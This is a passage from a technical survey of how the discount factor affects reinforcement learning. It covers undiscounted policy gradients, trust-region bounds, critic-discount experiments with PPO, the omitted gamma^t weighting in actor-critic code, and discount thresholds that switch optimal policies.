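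In experiments from 2015, Schulman and colleagues found that intermediate values of both γ and λ worked best. For balancing a pole on a cart, with 21 runs per setting, the best ranges were 0.96 to 0.99 for γ and 0.92 to 0.99 for λ. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk in episodes of up to 2,000 steps, the best ranges were 0.99 to 0.995 for γ and 0.96 to 0.99 for λ. The robot's discounts correspond to effective horizons of 100 to 200 steps, or one to two seconds of simulated time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives λ = 0.95 as a common starting point.

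### A value that jumps

More data reduces noise in a policy gradient estimate, but it cannot help in undiscounted tasks where the gradient does not exist. A gradient exists only if a small change in the policy causes a small change in the return. Lee and Ryu give an example with a few states in which this condition fails, even though every policy's value is finite.

In one example, the agent can stay where it is, which earns nothing, or leave, which leads to a total reward of −1. The best policy is to stay forever, with value 0. Suppose the agent instead leaves with probability p at each step. If p is above 0, however small, the agent will eventually leave, so the policy's value is −1 for every such p and jumps to 0 at p = 0.

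The gradient is zero for every p above 0, because reducing p from 0.5 to 0.001 only delays the loss. A policy-gradient learner therefore gets no signal that leaving is a mistake. A softmax output layer, the usual choice in deep reinforcement learning, gives every action a positive probability, so the learner also cannot represent the only better policy, p = 0.

A discount smooths the jump. If the penalty falls on the move itself, the discounted value is −p/(1 − γ(1−p)). At γ = 0.99, this is −0.50 for p = 0.01, −0.09 for p = 0.001 and 0 for p = 0, so reducing p now increases the value. At γ = 0.999, the value is −0.50 at p = 0.001, so the same rise happens over a range of probabilities ten times narrower.

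A time limit also removes the jump. If the episode stops after 1,000 steps, a policy with p = 0.001 has a 63% chance of leaving and a value of −0.63, while a policy with p = 0.0001 has a value of about −0.10. The undiscounted value is then a smooth function of p, and its gradient points towards staying.

In the wait-or-finish task, the mirror image of this example, a softmax policy can't end up waiting forever, as Q-learning can. It finishes with positive probability at each step, so it eventually earns the full point. But it may still be very slow. A policy that finishes with probability 0.001 per step takes 1,000 steps on average, and finishing sooner wouldn't increase its undiscounted return.

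### A gradient theorem without a discount

Lee and Ryu repair the theory by considering only policies that give every action a positive probability. They call a state recurrent under a policy if an agent that starts there is certain to return, and transient otherwise. An agent that starts in a recurrent state visits it an infinite number of times in expectation, while the expected number of visits to a transient state is finite.

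Which states are recurrent depends only on which moves have positive probability, not on how large those probabilities are. All policies that give every action a positive probability therefore have the same recurrent and transient states, and Lee and Ryu prove that the value is continuous across these policies. In the stay-or-leave example, the starting state is transient for every p above 0 and becomes recurrent at p = 0, where the value jumps.

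The standard formula for the policy gradient has a second problem at γ = 1. It weights each state by the discounted visitation measure, (1−γ)·Σ_t γ^t·Pr(s_t = s), which measures how often the policy visits the state and gives early visits more weight. At γ = 1 the factor in front is zero and the sum may be infinite, so the product can be undefined.

Lee and Ryu replace it with the transient visitation measure δ^π(s), which is the expected number of visits to s if s is transient and 0 if it is recurrent. Leaving out visits to recurrent states does not affect the return, because these states have an expected reward of zero whenever all values are finite. The measure is always finite, though it does not sum to 1. In the example, an agent that leaves with probability 0.01 per step spends an average of 100 steps in the starting state.

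The resulting theorem holds for every differentiable policy that gives all actions positive probability:

∇V = Σ_s δ^π(s) · E_a[∇ log π(a | s) · Q^π(s, a)].

This has the same form as the discounted theorem, with expected visits in place of discounted visits. In the stay-or-leave example, staying and leaving both have a Q-value of −1, so the formula correctly gives a gradient of zero.

With this gradient, Lee and Ryu prove that two algorithms converge. The first, projected policy gradient, keeps every action's probability above a fixed minimum α. After k updates, its distance from the best policy that meets this minimum is at most a constant divided by k. The constant depends on the number of states and actions, and it may grow as α shrinks.

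The second algorithm, natural policy gradient, rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. Its error also falls at least as fast as 1/k with a fixed step size, and geometrically if the step size grows at a suitable rate. The convergence rate does not depend directly on the size of the state and action spaces.

These guarantees show only that the natural policy gradient approaches the best value that can be approached by policies giving every action a positive probability, which may be lower than the true optimum. The two values are equal if no reward is negative, so the guarantees do extend to the true optimum in goal-reaching tasks with a reward of 1 for success. In the stay-or-leave example the values differ by 1, and in Lee and Ryu's experiment on it the error never shrinks to zero.

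The noise remains despite the theorem. When the learner estimates Q-values from sampled trajectories, the number of samples in Lee and Ryu's bound grows with the cube of the "transient half-life". This is the number of steps after which the agent, from any starting state, has at most a 50% chance of still being in a transient state. The bound also assumes a simulator that can start from any state and action.

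These results all apply to policies that store separate parameters for every state. Lee and Ryu leave for future work both neural networks and the ordinary softmax policy gradient, which omits the natural rescaling.

### How far an update may move the policy

Policy-gradient methods often take several steps using data from an older policy, to avoid collecting new data for each step. The data cover the states the old policy visits, but the new policy may visit others. A trust region limits how far the new policy may move from the old one, so that the old data don't become misleading.

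A bound in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), the paper that introduced the algorithm TRPO, makes this precise. Let α be the largest total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities in any state. (The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.) Let A be the largest advantage, in absolute value, of any action under the old policy. The new policy's return is at least the estimate from old data minus

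4·A·γ·α² / (1−γ)².

The squared term comes from multiplying two effects. The old and new policies have chosen different actions within the first k steps with probability at most k·α, so the state distribution used in the estimate is wrong at step k by at most about that much. Within a state, changing the policy changes the expected advantage by an amount proportional to α·A. The error at step k is therefore proportional to k·α²·A. Summing k·γ^k over all steps gives the factor γ/(1−γ)².

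At γ = 1 this sum is infinite. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) derived a "vanishing theorem" from this in *Fibration Policy Optimization*. They calculate that the bound permits changes up to a radius of (1−γ)/(8γ), which is 0 at γ = 1, so the only policy in the permitted region is the old one. The same happens if the region is defined by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

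| γ | Factor γ/(1−γ)² | Permitted radius | Episode length with about the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9,900 | 0.00126 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 999,000 | 0.000125 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 99,990,000 | 0.0000125 | 10,000 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | none |

The last column comes from a lemma proved in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022). The lemma holds when the expected episode length is at most T_max for every policy and starting state. At γ = 1, the penalty is then 4·A·T_max² times the largest KL divergence in any state, so T_max² replaces γ/(1−γ)².

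For an undiscounted task of 1,000 steps, the factor is 1,000,000, about the same as for γ = 0.999. The vanishing theorem therefore applies to a formula that allows endless episodes, and an undiscounted task with a time limit still has a trust region of positive size. Li and colleagues also write that their theorem does not rule out a useful trust region with a tuned radius.

A finite penalty can still be far too large to use. With advantages of at most 1 point and 1,000 steps, keeping the penalty below 1 point requires a KL divergence below 0.00000025 in every state. The problem gets worse with longer episodes. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider 4,096 steps, a KL divergence of 0.0001 per step and a final reward between 0 and 1. The classical bound then allows an error of 1,677, which is too large to guarantee any improvement.

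They derive tighter bounds that grow with T^1.5 or T instead of T². In the same example, with a total divergence of 0.01 over the sequence, the tightest of these still allows an error of 8.2, more than the largest possible reward. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves two undiscounted bounds, one with the factor T(T−1) and one that grows only in proportion to the expected sum of the per-step changes. The second becomes tighter for long episodes. If the policy changes by the same total variation distance d at every step, this happens once d exceeds 2/(T−1), or about 0.002 for 1,000 steps.

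Practical algorithms never apply the theoretical penalty. TRPO replaces it with a fixed limit on the KL divergence to allow larger updates. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, adds that no single penalty coefficient works well across problems, or even throughout one training run. PPO instead limits how much an update can gain from changing the probability of a sampled action. Neither limit contains the factor 1/(1−γ)², so both algorithms run at γ = 1, and the vanishing theorem can't explain why they often perform worse at that setting.

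### Tests of the critic's discount

Zhang and colleagues looked for the explanation in the critic. They trained PPO on simulated MuJoCo robots, with episodes limited to 1,000 steps, and judged it by the undiscounted return. The state included the time step. They varied only the critic's discount, using 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1. The policy updates weighted every step of the episode equally.

In these experiments, the best critic discount was always below 1, and a discount of exactly 1 usually reduced performance. Each learning curve averaged 30 runs, with the learning rate tuned separately for each configuration. The experiments left out GAE because its λ has a similar effect to γ and would have confounded the comparison.

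The obvious explanation is noise. In this version of PPO, the critic is almost always trained on the observed return for the rest of the episode, and a discount sharply reduces the variance of that return. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by switching to the bootstrapped one-step target r + γ·V(s′). For a given critic, the variance of this target is proportional to γ², so lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 reduces it by only 2%.

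At γ = 1, the one-step target did better than the full return in four tasks, which supports the noise explanation. If noise in the observed returns were the only problem, the discount should hardly matter with the one-step target, but discounts below 1 still worked better than 1.

A further experiment reduced the remaining noise by sampling extra transitions. At each state, the experimenters reset the simulator, tried additional actions and averaged the resulting one-step targets for the critic. They did not count these extra transitions as experience. In every version, they also calculated the advantages for the policy update without a discount, to limit any effect of γ on the noise in that update.

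The extra transitions had roughly the effect expected from averaging when the critic's discount was 0.99, but with a discount of 1, adding any of them significantly reduced performance in four of the six tasks. These transitions lead to states on which the critic has not trained, so the accuracy of their targets depends on how well the critic generalises to those states. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it generalises worse at γ = 1.

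They suggest that a long horizon makes it harder for the network to learn a good representation, meaning the features its lower layers compute from the state. To separate this effect from noise, they used critics that predict the undiscounted reward over the next H steps, so they could vary H without discounting the targets. When the network learned predictions only for horizons up to H, the best H was usually below 1,024. When it learned all 1,024 horizons with shared features regardless of H, and the policy used only the prediction for H, the longest horizon was almost always among the best.

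In both versions, a small H gives the policy the same kind of short-sighted prediction, but the features also specialise in short horizons only in the first. Shortening the horizon helped only in that version. This is good evidence that the features matter, and it suggests that the network had enough capacity to predict all the horizons at once.

A small calculation without sampling noise supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues generated random rewards for a chain of 100 states and described each state with 30 random features, with some states sharing nearly identical features. They computed the true values exactly and found the best linear fit to them. The relative error of the best fit, averaged over 10,000 random draws per point, grew with γ. They do not claim that a higher discount factor always makes values harder to represent.

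Most of the robot tasks reward movement at every step, which favours discounting. An action's important effects tend to arrive soon, so a critic that ignores distant rewards loses little. The experiments show that an undiscounted critic can be harder to train, but they do not show that a discount of 0.99 would be safe on a task with important delayed effects.

### Where longer horizons help and then fail

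NetHack is a dungeon game with much longer dependencies. Successful human games take 10,000 to 100,000 turns. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on NetHack with a reward for revealing new parts of the map, using 8 billion steps for each discount factor and five random seeds.

Returns rose steadily as γ increased to 0.9995, an effective horizon of 2,000 steps, so distant rewards matter in this task. Returns collapsed at higher values of γ. Matthews and colleagues think the higher variance of the return estimates probably caused the collapse, but their sweep does not separate variance from other possible causes.

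In the independent-noise model, a long episode at γ = 0.9995 has a return variance of about 1,000σ², the same as an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.9999, the variance is about 5,000σ². Under this model, raising γ therefore increases the amount of data needed but does not cause a sudden failure. A critic that generalises poorly over long horizons, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, could make performance fall more steeply as γ rises.

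The same paper tests a hierarchical agent. A controller chooses how to weight several reward functions, and a lower-level policy pursues that combination for up to 128 steps. With the lower-level discount fixed at 0.999, changing the controller's discount had little effect. Even with a controller discount near 0.99, the agent outperformed PPO with a discount of 0.9995. Matthews and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to better exploration, not to longer-term planning.

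An earlier study found both the instability at γ = 1 and a partial remedy for it. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, built three puzzles for a simulated robot, with episodes of up to 2,000 steps:

- In PointTSP, the robot must visit 15 zones as quickly as possible.
- TimedTSP adds a deadline for each zone, and the episode ends if the robot misses one.
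- ColourMatch has six coloured zones that change colour when the robot visits them, and the robot must make them all match.

The robot received frequent rewards for partial progress, so poor exploration was not the main obstacle. Li and colleagues trained ordinary PPO with γ = 0.99, 0.9975 and 1, and scored each version by its undiscounted return. Training with a discount gave better final results on all three puzzles, with the largest difference on TimedTSP.

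One experiment measured the noise by running partly trained policies 20 times each from the same starting state. At γ = 1, the variance of the return rose drastically as the measured horizon grew to 2,000 steps, while at γ = 0.99 it stayed relatively low. High-variance states can dominate the critic's training loss and worsen its predictions in other states. The critic may also overfit to the returns in the current batch.

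Their remedy was a critic that predicts both the mean and the standard deviation of the return, and makes smaller updates to the mean where the predicted standard deviation is large. Undiscounted training worked much better with this critic than with the ordinary one, and the final results were similar to or better than those of discounted PPO. At γ = 0.99, the new critic did not help and sometimes made results worse.

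The table gives average undiscounted returns over 500 episodes. In the hierarchical agent, a high-level policy trained without a discount chooses the next zone, and a low-level policy steers towards it.

| Puzzle | PPO, γ = 0.99 | PPO with mean-and-spread critic, γ = 1 | Hierarchical agent, γ = 1 at the high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointTSP | 23.48 | 23.36 | 24.24 |
| TimedTSP | 14.15 | 16.19 | 21.95 |
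| ColourMatch | 16.45 | 16.33 | 18.95 |

Removing the discount made a clear difference only on TimedTSP, where the robot often has to pass nearby zones to reach one whose deadline is close. In one such layout, the discounted learner always went to the nearest zone first and usually failed soon after, while the undiscounted learner went straight to the two most urgent zones in every run. On the other two puzzles, the learners scored almost the same, and the discounted one generally needed less experience.

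The hierarchical agent did best on all three puzzles and showed none of the instability of ordinary undiscounted PPO. Its high-level policy makes far fewer decisions per episode, but it also relies on a designer's knowledge that zones are the right units for planning. General-purpose hierarchical methods without that knowledge did no better than ordinary PPO.

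## What actor-critic code optimises when it discounts only the critic

In Zhang and colleagues' PPO experiments, the critic used a discount while the policy update gave every step of the episode equal weight. Most actor-critic code works this way, although many of the papers it is based on state a discounted objective, whose gradient gives later steps less weight.

### The missing factor

The gradient of the expected discounted return is

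∇J_γ = E[Σ_t γ^t · Q_γ(s_t, a_t) · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)],

where Q_γ is the discounted action value. The common update is

F_γ = E[Σ_t Q_γ(s_t, a_t) · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)].

The discounted objective weights a reward received k steps after step t by γ^(t+k). Q_γ discounts only from step t, so it includes γ^k, and the remaining factor γ^t has to be applied separately. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in the software library Stable Baselines. All eight left out γ^t, and only one of the corresponding papers mentioned the omission.

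A four-step chain shows what the factor does. An agent passes through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order, regardless of its actions. At each position it picks a number, and its reward is minus the squared distance between that number and the position. The policy's only parameter is θ, the average number it picks, so θ cannot match all four positions. On average, the update at position s moves θ towards s by an amount proportional to the distance between them times the weight of that step.

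| Step | Position | Weight in the discounted gradient (γ = 0.5) | Weight in the common update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.125 | 1 |

The discounted gradient is zero at θ = 0.73, and the common update is zero at θ = 1.5. The undiscounted return is best at θ = 1.5, where the squared distances add up to 5, compared with 7.4 at θ = 0.73.

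Thomas (2014), *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, ran this kind of test on a chain of 100 positions between 0 and 1. Algorithms that included γ^t found the discounted optimum, which by the same calculation is about 0.45 at γ = 0.995 and 0.01 at γ = 0.5. Algorithms without it stayed near 0.5 at both discounts. Thomas treats this as a bias because the algorithms were said to maximise the discounted return, but 0.5 is the right answer for an undiscounted specification. The example is favourable, though, because actions have no delayed effects, so the critic's discount does no harm.

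Thomas also analyses the common update in tasks that never end. Let d(s) be the long-run fraction of time the policy spends in state s. For any γ, the average reward per step equals (1−γ)·Σ_s d(s)·V_γ(s). Changing the policy changes both V_γ and d, but the common update accounts only for the change in V_γ. Thomas proves, for natural policy gradients, that the update follows the average-reward gradient when the contribution from the change in d is zero. This happens, for instance, when actions do not affect which states the agent visits, but in most control tasks they do.

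Thomas did not recommend restoring γ^t as a general remedy. At γ = 0.99, this factor gives step 500 a weight of 0.0066, so the learner makes almost no use of data from late in an episode. Ending each episode with probability 1−γ after every step and training without a discount would also be unbiased, but it would discard even more data.

### An update that is not a gradient

Nota and Thomas prove that the common update need not be the gradient of any function, so in general there is no hidden objective that it climbs. Their proof uses a task with two decisions. The agent continues past the first state with probability p₁ and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. In the second state, it collects a reward of 1 with probability p₂. Each probability is a sigmoid function of its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂. The common update is

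- γ·p₁(1−p₁)·p₂ for θ₁
- p₁·p₂(1−p₂) for θ₂.

If these expressions were the partial derivatives of one smooth function, the derivative of the first with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to θ₁. Instead, these two derivatives differ by a factor of γ, because the critic discounts the reward when evaluating the earlier decision but not the later one.

This alone is harmless, because both expressions are positive and the update still raises p₁ and p₂ towards the best policy. Nota and Thomas point out that temporal-difference learning, the standard way to train a critic by bootstrapping, is not generally a gradient method either, yet it converges under suitable conditions.

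Their counterexample shows that the common update can also lead to the worst possible policy. The agent has two actions, A and B, and one parameter sets the probability p of choosing A in every state. In the first state, A earns +1 and B earns −1, and both lead to the same second state. There, A earns −2 and leads to a final reward of +100, while B earns +2 and leads to a final reward of −100.

| | Always A | Always B |
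|---|---|---|
| Reward at step 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Reward at step 1 | −2 | +2 |
| Reward at step 2 | +100 | −100 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted return | 99 | −99 |

With γ = 0, the critic counts only the immediate reward. The first state contributes 2p(1−p) to the common update, because A earns 2 points more than B there. The second state contributes −4p(1−p), because A earns 4 points less. The total is −2p(1−p), which is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so exact updates push the policy towards always choosing B. That policy has the lowest possible return with or without the discount. The correct discounted gradient would leave out the second state and so lead to A. The undiscounted gradient, 198p(1−p), would also lead to A.

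In this version, any γ above 0.01 avoids the failure. Nota and Thomas point out that similar examples exist at γ = 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough. For example, with γ = 0.99, 100 steps between the first two rewards and 1,000 between the last two, the discounted return is about 0.27 for always choosing A and about −0.27 for always choosing B. The common update still leads to B, because its contributions are 2p(1−p) and about −3.99p(1−p).

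The example depends on the shared parameter. With a separate parameter for each state, the update would lead to A in the first state and B in the second, which is optimal at γ = 0 but has an undiscounted return of −97. A neural network shares parameters among all states, although it can usually still produce different outputs for them.

### The same update as an approximation to the undiscounted gradient

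If the specification is undiscounted, the correct gradient uses the undiscounted action value Q_1 and has no γ^t factor, because γ = 1. The common update therefore weights the states correctly, and its only error is using Q_γ instead of Q_1. In the counterexample, the second state should contribute +196p(1−p) to the gradient, but it contributes −4p(1−p) because the critic omits the final reward.

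An identity that Tang and colleagues use makes the error explicit. For an episode that ends,

expected undiscounted return = E[V_γ(s_0) + (1−γ)·(V_γ(s_1) + V_γ(s_2) + …)].

In the corridor at γ = 0.9, the starting value for walking right is 0.77 and the later values add up to 12.25, so the formula gives 0.77 + 0.1 × 12.25 = 2, the undiscounted return. A change in the policy affects this expression by changing the value of each state and which states the agent visits. Tang and colleagues prove that the common update is exactly the part of the undiscounted gradient that comes from the changing values. Estimating the other part would require adding up V_γ over the rest of the episode, which brings back the long-horizon problem that the discount was meant to avoid.

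The omitted part of the gradient carries a factor of 1−γ. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) uses this to prove that the common update can reach a stationary point of the undiscounted return, where the undiscounted gradient is zero. This requires the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace and 1−γ to shrink at least in proportion to it. The proof also assumes episodes of limited length and a smoothness condition that, as Nota acknowledges, standard neural networks rarely satisfy. It does not cover training with γ fixed at 0.99.

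### Expanding one discount in terms of another

Tang and colleagues' Taylor expansion estimates values for a high discount γ′ from values for a lower discount γ. The zeroth-order estimate is V_γ. The first-order estimate adds a correction, computed by treating (γ′−γ)·V_γ(next state) as the reward at every step and discounting these rewards by γ. Each higher order adds another correction, computed in the same way from the previous one.

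For a reward n steps away, this amounts to writing its weight γ′^n as (γ + (γ′−γ))^n, expanding, and keeping the first K+1 terms. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 1, the value of walking right is 0.77 at order 0, 1.55 at order 1, 1.89 at order 2 and 1.98 at order 3. Walking left is worth 1 at every order, so the first-order correction is enough to make the right exit best again.

Convergence can be slow when the two discounts are far apart. The bound on the error is multiplied by (γ′−γ)/(1−γ) with each additional order, which is 0.9 for γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.999. With sampled data, each order also adds noise.

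The same expansion applies to the weights on the steps of a policy update. At order 0, step t has weight γ^t, which gives the correct discounted gradient. As the order grows, the weight approaches γ′^t. When γ′ = 1, this limit is the common update, which drops γ^t and weights all steps equally. Later decisions then count as much as early ones, but the critic still uses γ to discount the rewards that follow each decision.

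Tang and colleagues tested both uses of the expansion with PPO on simulated robots. They used five random seeds and measured the undiscounted return over 1,000 steps. Mixing a small amount of the first-order estimate into the action values generally improved on ordinary PPO with γ = 0.99. The mixing weight needed careful tuning, and the best value was 0.01.

Changing the step weights also helped. The experiments used order 100 and γ′ = 0.999, which give weights very close to 0.999^t, falling to 0.37 at the time limit of 1,000 steps. The paper suggests that late updates deserve less weight because the evaluation stops at that limit, so the gain may come from the time limit rather than from a better approximation of the undiscounted gradient.

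### When the objective really is discounted

Zhang and colleagues also tested PPO with and without the factor γ^t on 12 tasks scored by discounted return. Each task paired one of two simulated robots, Ant or HalfCheetah, with a particular discount. Ordinary PPO, which leaves out the factor, did better on 8 of them, even though the gradient of the discounted return includes the factor.

Late steps may help the network learn useful features. To test this, the experimenters gave the policy network two outputs on top of shared layers. The first output controlled the robot and was trained with weight γ^t. The second was trained with the remaining weight, 1−γ^t, and was periodically reset to match the first, so it could affect behaviour mainly through the shared layers. This version improved on PPO with γ^t in all 8 tasks and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5, which suggests that much of the benefit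 of omitting γ^t comes from the features.

In a further experiment, the reward changed sign once γ^t fell below 0.05 (step 59 at γ = 0.95), so behaviour that earned points early in the episode lost them later. Ordinary PPO did much worse than both alternatives in 10 of the 12 tasks, because it trained its policy directly on late steps that hardly affected the discounted score.

If the specification is undiscounted, the same experiment would support the opposite choice. In a 1,000-step episode at γ = 0.95, about 940 steps come after the sign change, so a learner that gives them almost no weight neglects most of the return.

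### Corrections and newer results

*Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (Che, Vasan and Mahmood, 2023) proposes a less noisy correction than weighting by γ^t. A second network uses the time stamps of recorded steps to learn the average weight each state should have. Early and late visits to a state share this weight, so the learner does not discard the late ones. In the paper's experiments, the method matched or exceeded the uncorrected algorithms on several standard control tasks. However, the correction targets the discounted objective, so it moves the state weights in the wrong direction when the task is undiscounted.

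Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, show that omitting γ^t matters much less when the policy has separate parameters for every state. They prove that the common update, if computed exactly, then still converges to the best possible discounted return. For episodic tasks, the proof requires that every policy eventually ends the episode and that episodes can start in any non-terminal state. The weight on a state affects how fast the policy improves there, but the critic determines which action gains probability. Omitting γ^t can speed up or slow down the final stage of convergence, depending on the task.

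This is consistent with Nota and Thomas's counterexample, where one parameter controls every state. With separate parameters for each state, the common update converges to a policy that is optimal for the critic's discount, so equal weights do not ensure that the update optimises an undiscounted objective.

For neural networks and other general policies, Wang and colleagues bound the total absolute difference between the discounted and undiscounted state distributions by 2L(1−γ), where L is an upper limit on the expected episode length. This difference can never exceed 2, so for L = 1,000 the bound is informative only when γ exceeds 0.999. In their experiments on two small grid worlds and a swinging two-link arm, training with and without γ^t generally became more similar as γ approached 1. At lower values of γ, the common update, which omits γ^t, often learned faster, though not in every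 setting.

### What this means for an undiscounted specification

If the task is undiscounted, the designer should leave γ^t out of the policy update. In a 1,000-step task with γ = 0.99, including it would put half the weight on the first 69 steps. The critic's discount is the one that needs justification. It can help with noise and with learning good features, as the undiscounted robot experiments showed, but it can also reverse the ranking of two actions.

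With a neural network, ranking actions wrongly in some states can also lead to worse decisions in others, as in the example with one shared parameter. With separate parameters for every state, and under Wang and colleagues' conditions, the eventual shortfall in undiscounted return depends only on the critic's discount. The shortfall is zero if every policy optimal at that discount is also optimal without discounting.

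## How a small change in the discount changes the optimal policy

### A small reward soon or a larger one later

Whether a discounted learner finds the best undiscounted policy depends on the task's threshold discounts, the values of γ at which one policy overtakes another. The simplest threshold comes from a choice between two rewards. An agent can collect a reward a now or wait k more steps for a larger reward b. With a discount, waiting is worth γ^k·b, which equals a when

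γ = (a/b)^(1/k).

An agent in a corridor can walk left to an exit worth 1 or right to an exit worth 2, which takes nine more moves to reach. The two exits have equal discounted value when γ = (1/2)^(1/9) ≈ 0.926. The optimal policy is to walk left below this threshold and right above it, so raising γ from 0.92 to 0.93 reverses the policy.

The table gives the threshold for three ratios of the smaller reward to the larger one.

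| Extra delay k (steps) | a/b = 0.1 | a/b = 0.5 | a/b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.933 | 0.9895 |
| 100 | 0.9772 | 0.9931 | 0.99895 |
| 1,000 | 0.9977 | 0.99931 | 0.999895 |

For a long delay k, the optimal policy switches to waiting for the larger reward when the effective horizon is about k/ln(b/a), where a is the smaller reward and b is the larger. The horizon needed therefore grows in proportion to the delay. A horizon equal to the delay is enough only if the larger reward is more than about 2.7 times the smaller one. If the larger reward is twice the smaller, the horizon must be about 1.4 times the delay, and if the smaller reward is 90% of the larger, it must be about 9.5 times the delay. At γ = 0.99, an agent will not wait more than 69 steps to double its reward.

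The formula also applies to some tasks that never end. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) adapts an example by Sridhar Mahadevan in which a robot repeatedly chooses between two loops. The printer loop takes 5 steps and gives 5 points at its end, an average of 1 per step. The mail loop takes 10 steps and gives 20 points at its end, an average of 2 per step. Over ten steps, choosing the mail loop gives up 5 points at step 5 to gain 15 more at step 10, so the threshold is (5/15)^(1/5) ≈ 0.803. (Mahadevan had put it at 0.75, which Schneckenreither corrects.) If both loops were a hundred times as long, with the same averages, the threshold would be 0.998.

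### Why the policy changes abruptly

In a task with finitely many states and actions, the thresholds divide the discounts from 0 to 1 into a finite number of intervals. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) states this well-known result as a lemma. The set of optimal policies stays the same within each interval and changes at each boundary. The number of intervals is finite because the discounted return of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two different such ratios can be equal at only finitely many points.

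*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) bounds how many sets of optimal policies can appear as γ varies. The bound is proportional to the number of states and to the number of pairs of distinct visiting patterns. A visiting pattern describes how often a policy visits each state from a given start. The number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of states, so in a large task the bound shows little more than that the number of sets is finite.

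At a threshold, the two competing policies have equal discounted returns, so the best achievable discounted return changes continuously with γ. Feinberg and He use this continuity to estimate the optimal value at one discount factor from the solution at another. But the undiscounted return of the chosen policy is not continuous in γ, so it can stay the same while γ rises from 0.93 to 0.99 and then jump when γ rises by another 0.001.

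Some tasks have no threshold value of γ at which the optimal policy changes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that in a deterministic environment, some reward function makes the optimal policy change with γ if and only if the environment can offer the agent a choice between a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one. Where no such choice is possible, taking the best immediate reward is optimal at every γ between 0 and 1.

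### Putting off a cost forever

The loss in the corridor is limited to 1 point. When an agent incurs costs instead of collecting rewards, moving the discount across a threshold can make the loss infinite. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six positions on a line, numbered 0 to 5. A robot starts at 0 and can move one position left or right. A move from position x costs x + 1, so a move left from 0 costs 1 and leaves the robot at 0. The task ends at position 5 with no further cost.

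Going straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever, so its undiscounted cost is infinite. With a discount, staying costs only 1/(1−γ), and it is the better choice when

1/(1−γ) < 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴.

| γ | Discounted cost of staying | Discounted cost of going | Optimal choice | Undiscounted cost of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.916 | 11.905 | 11.944 | Stay | Infinite |
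| 0.917 | 12.048 | 11.977 | Go | 15 |

Changing γ by one thousandth switches the optimal policy between never arriving and taking the direct route. The discounted costs of these two policies differ by less than 0.1 on either side of the threshold, so an error of that size in a learned value function could also reverse the choice.

Whether the robot finishes also depends on where it starts. At γ = 0.9, a robot at position 1 returns to 0 and stays there, because the discounted cost is 11, compared with 11.6 for finishing. From position 2, the discounted cost is 10.7 for finishing and 12.9 for going back, so the robot finishes. A test that started episodes near the goal would therefore miss the failure.

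The rising costs cause the problem. If every move cost 1, finishing after n moves would have a discounted cost of 1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1), which is always less than the cost of continuing forever. Yin and colleagues prove more generally that in a deterministic task with the same reward on every step and no extra reward at the end, discounting preserves the ranking of policies at every γ.

Georgiev and colleagues also prove that this failure can occur in tasks other than the line. For any task with a reachable goal and some path that contains a loop, there are positive step costs and a discount for which the optimal discounted policy never reaches the goal. They acknowledge that a careful choice of γ could prevent this, but they regard discounting as a heuristic and recommend ending the task at the goal or minimising average cost.

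When costs are fixed and positive, we can calculate a safe range for γ. If every step costs at least c, looping forever has a discounted cost of at least c/(1−γ). If some route to the goal costs C in total, looping costs more than that route whenever γ > 1 − c/C. On the line, c = 1 and C = 15, so the robot finishes for any γ above 0.933.

### A loop that seems to defeat every discount

That calculation fails if part of the loop gives a positive reward. Yin and colleagues describe a three-state task and write that its discounted-optimal policy has the worst possible total return however close γ is to 1. In state 1, the agent can stay or move to state 2, and either action gives a reward of −1. In state 2, it can finish with a reward of −1 or return to state 1 with a reward of γ.

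An agent that goes round the loop forever receives −1, γ, −1, γ and so on. Its discounted return from state 1 is (−1 + γ²)/(1 − γ²) = −1. Finishing returns −1 − γ, which is worse for every γ above 0. If the same rewards are summed without discounting, the agent loses 1 − γ each round, so the loop's total is minus infinity, while finishing returns −2.

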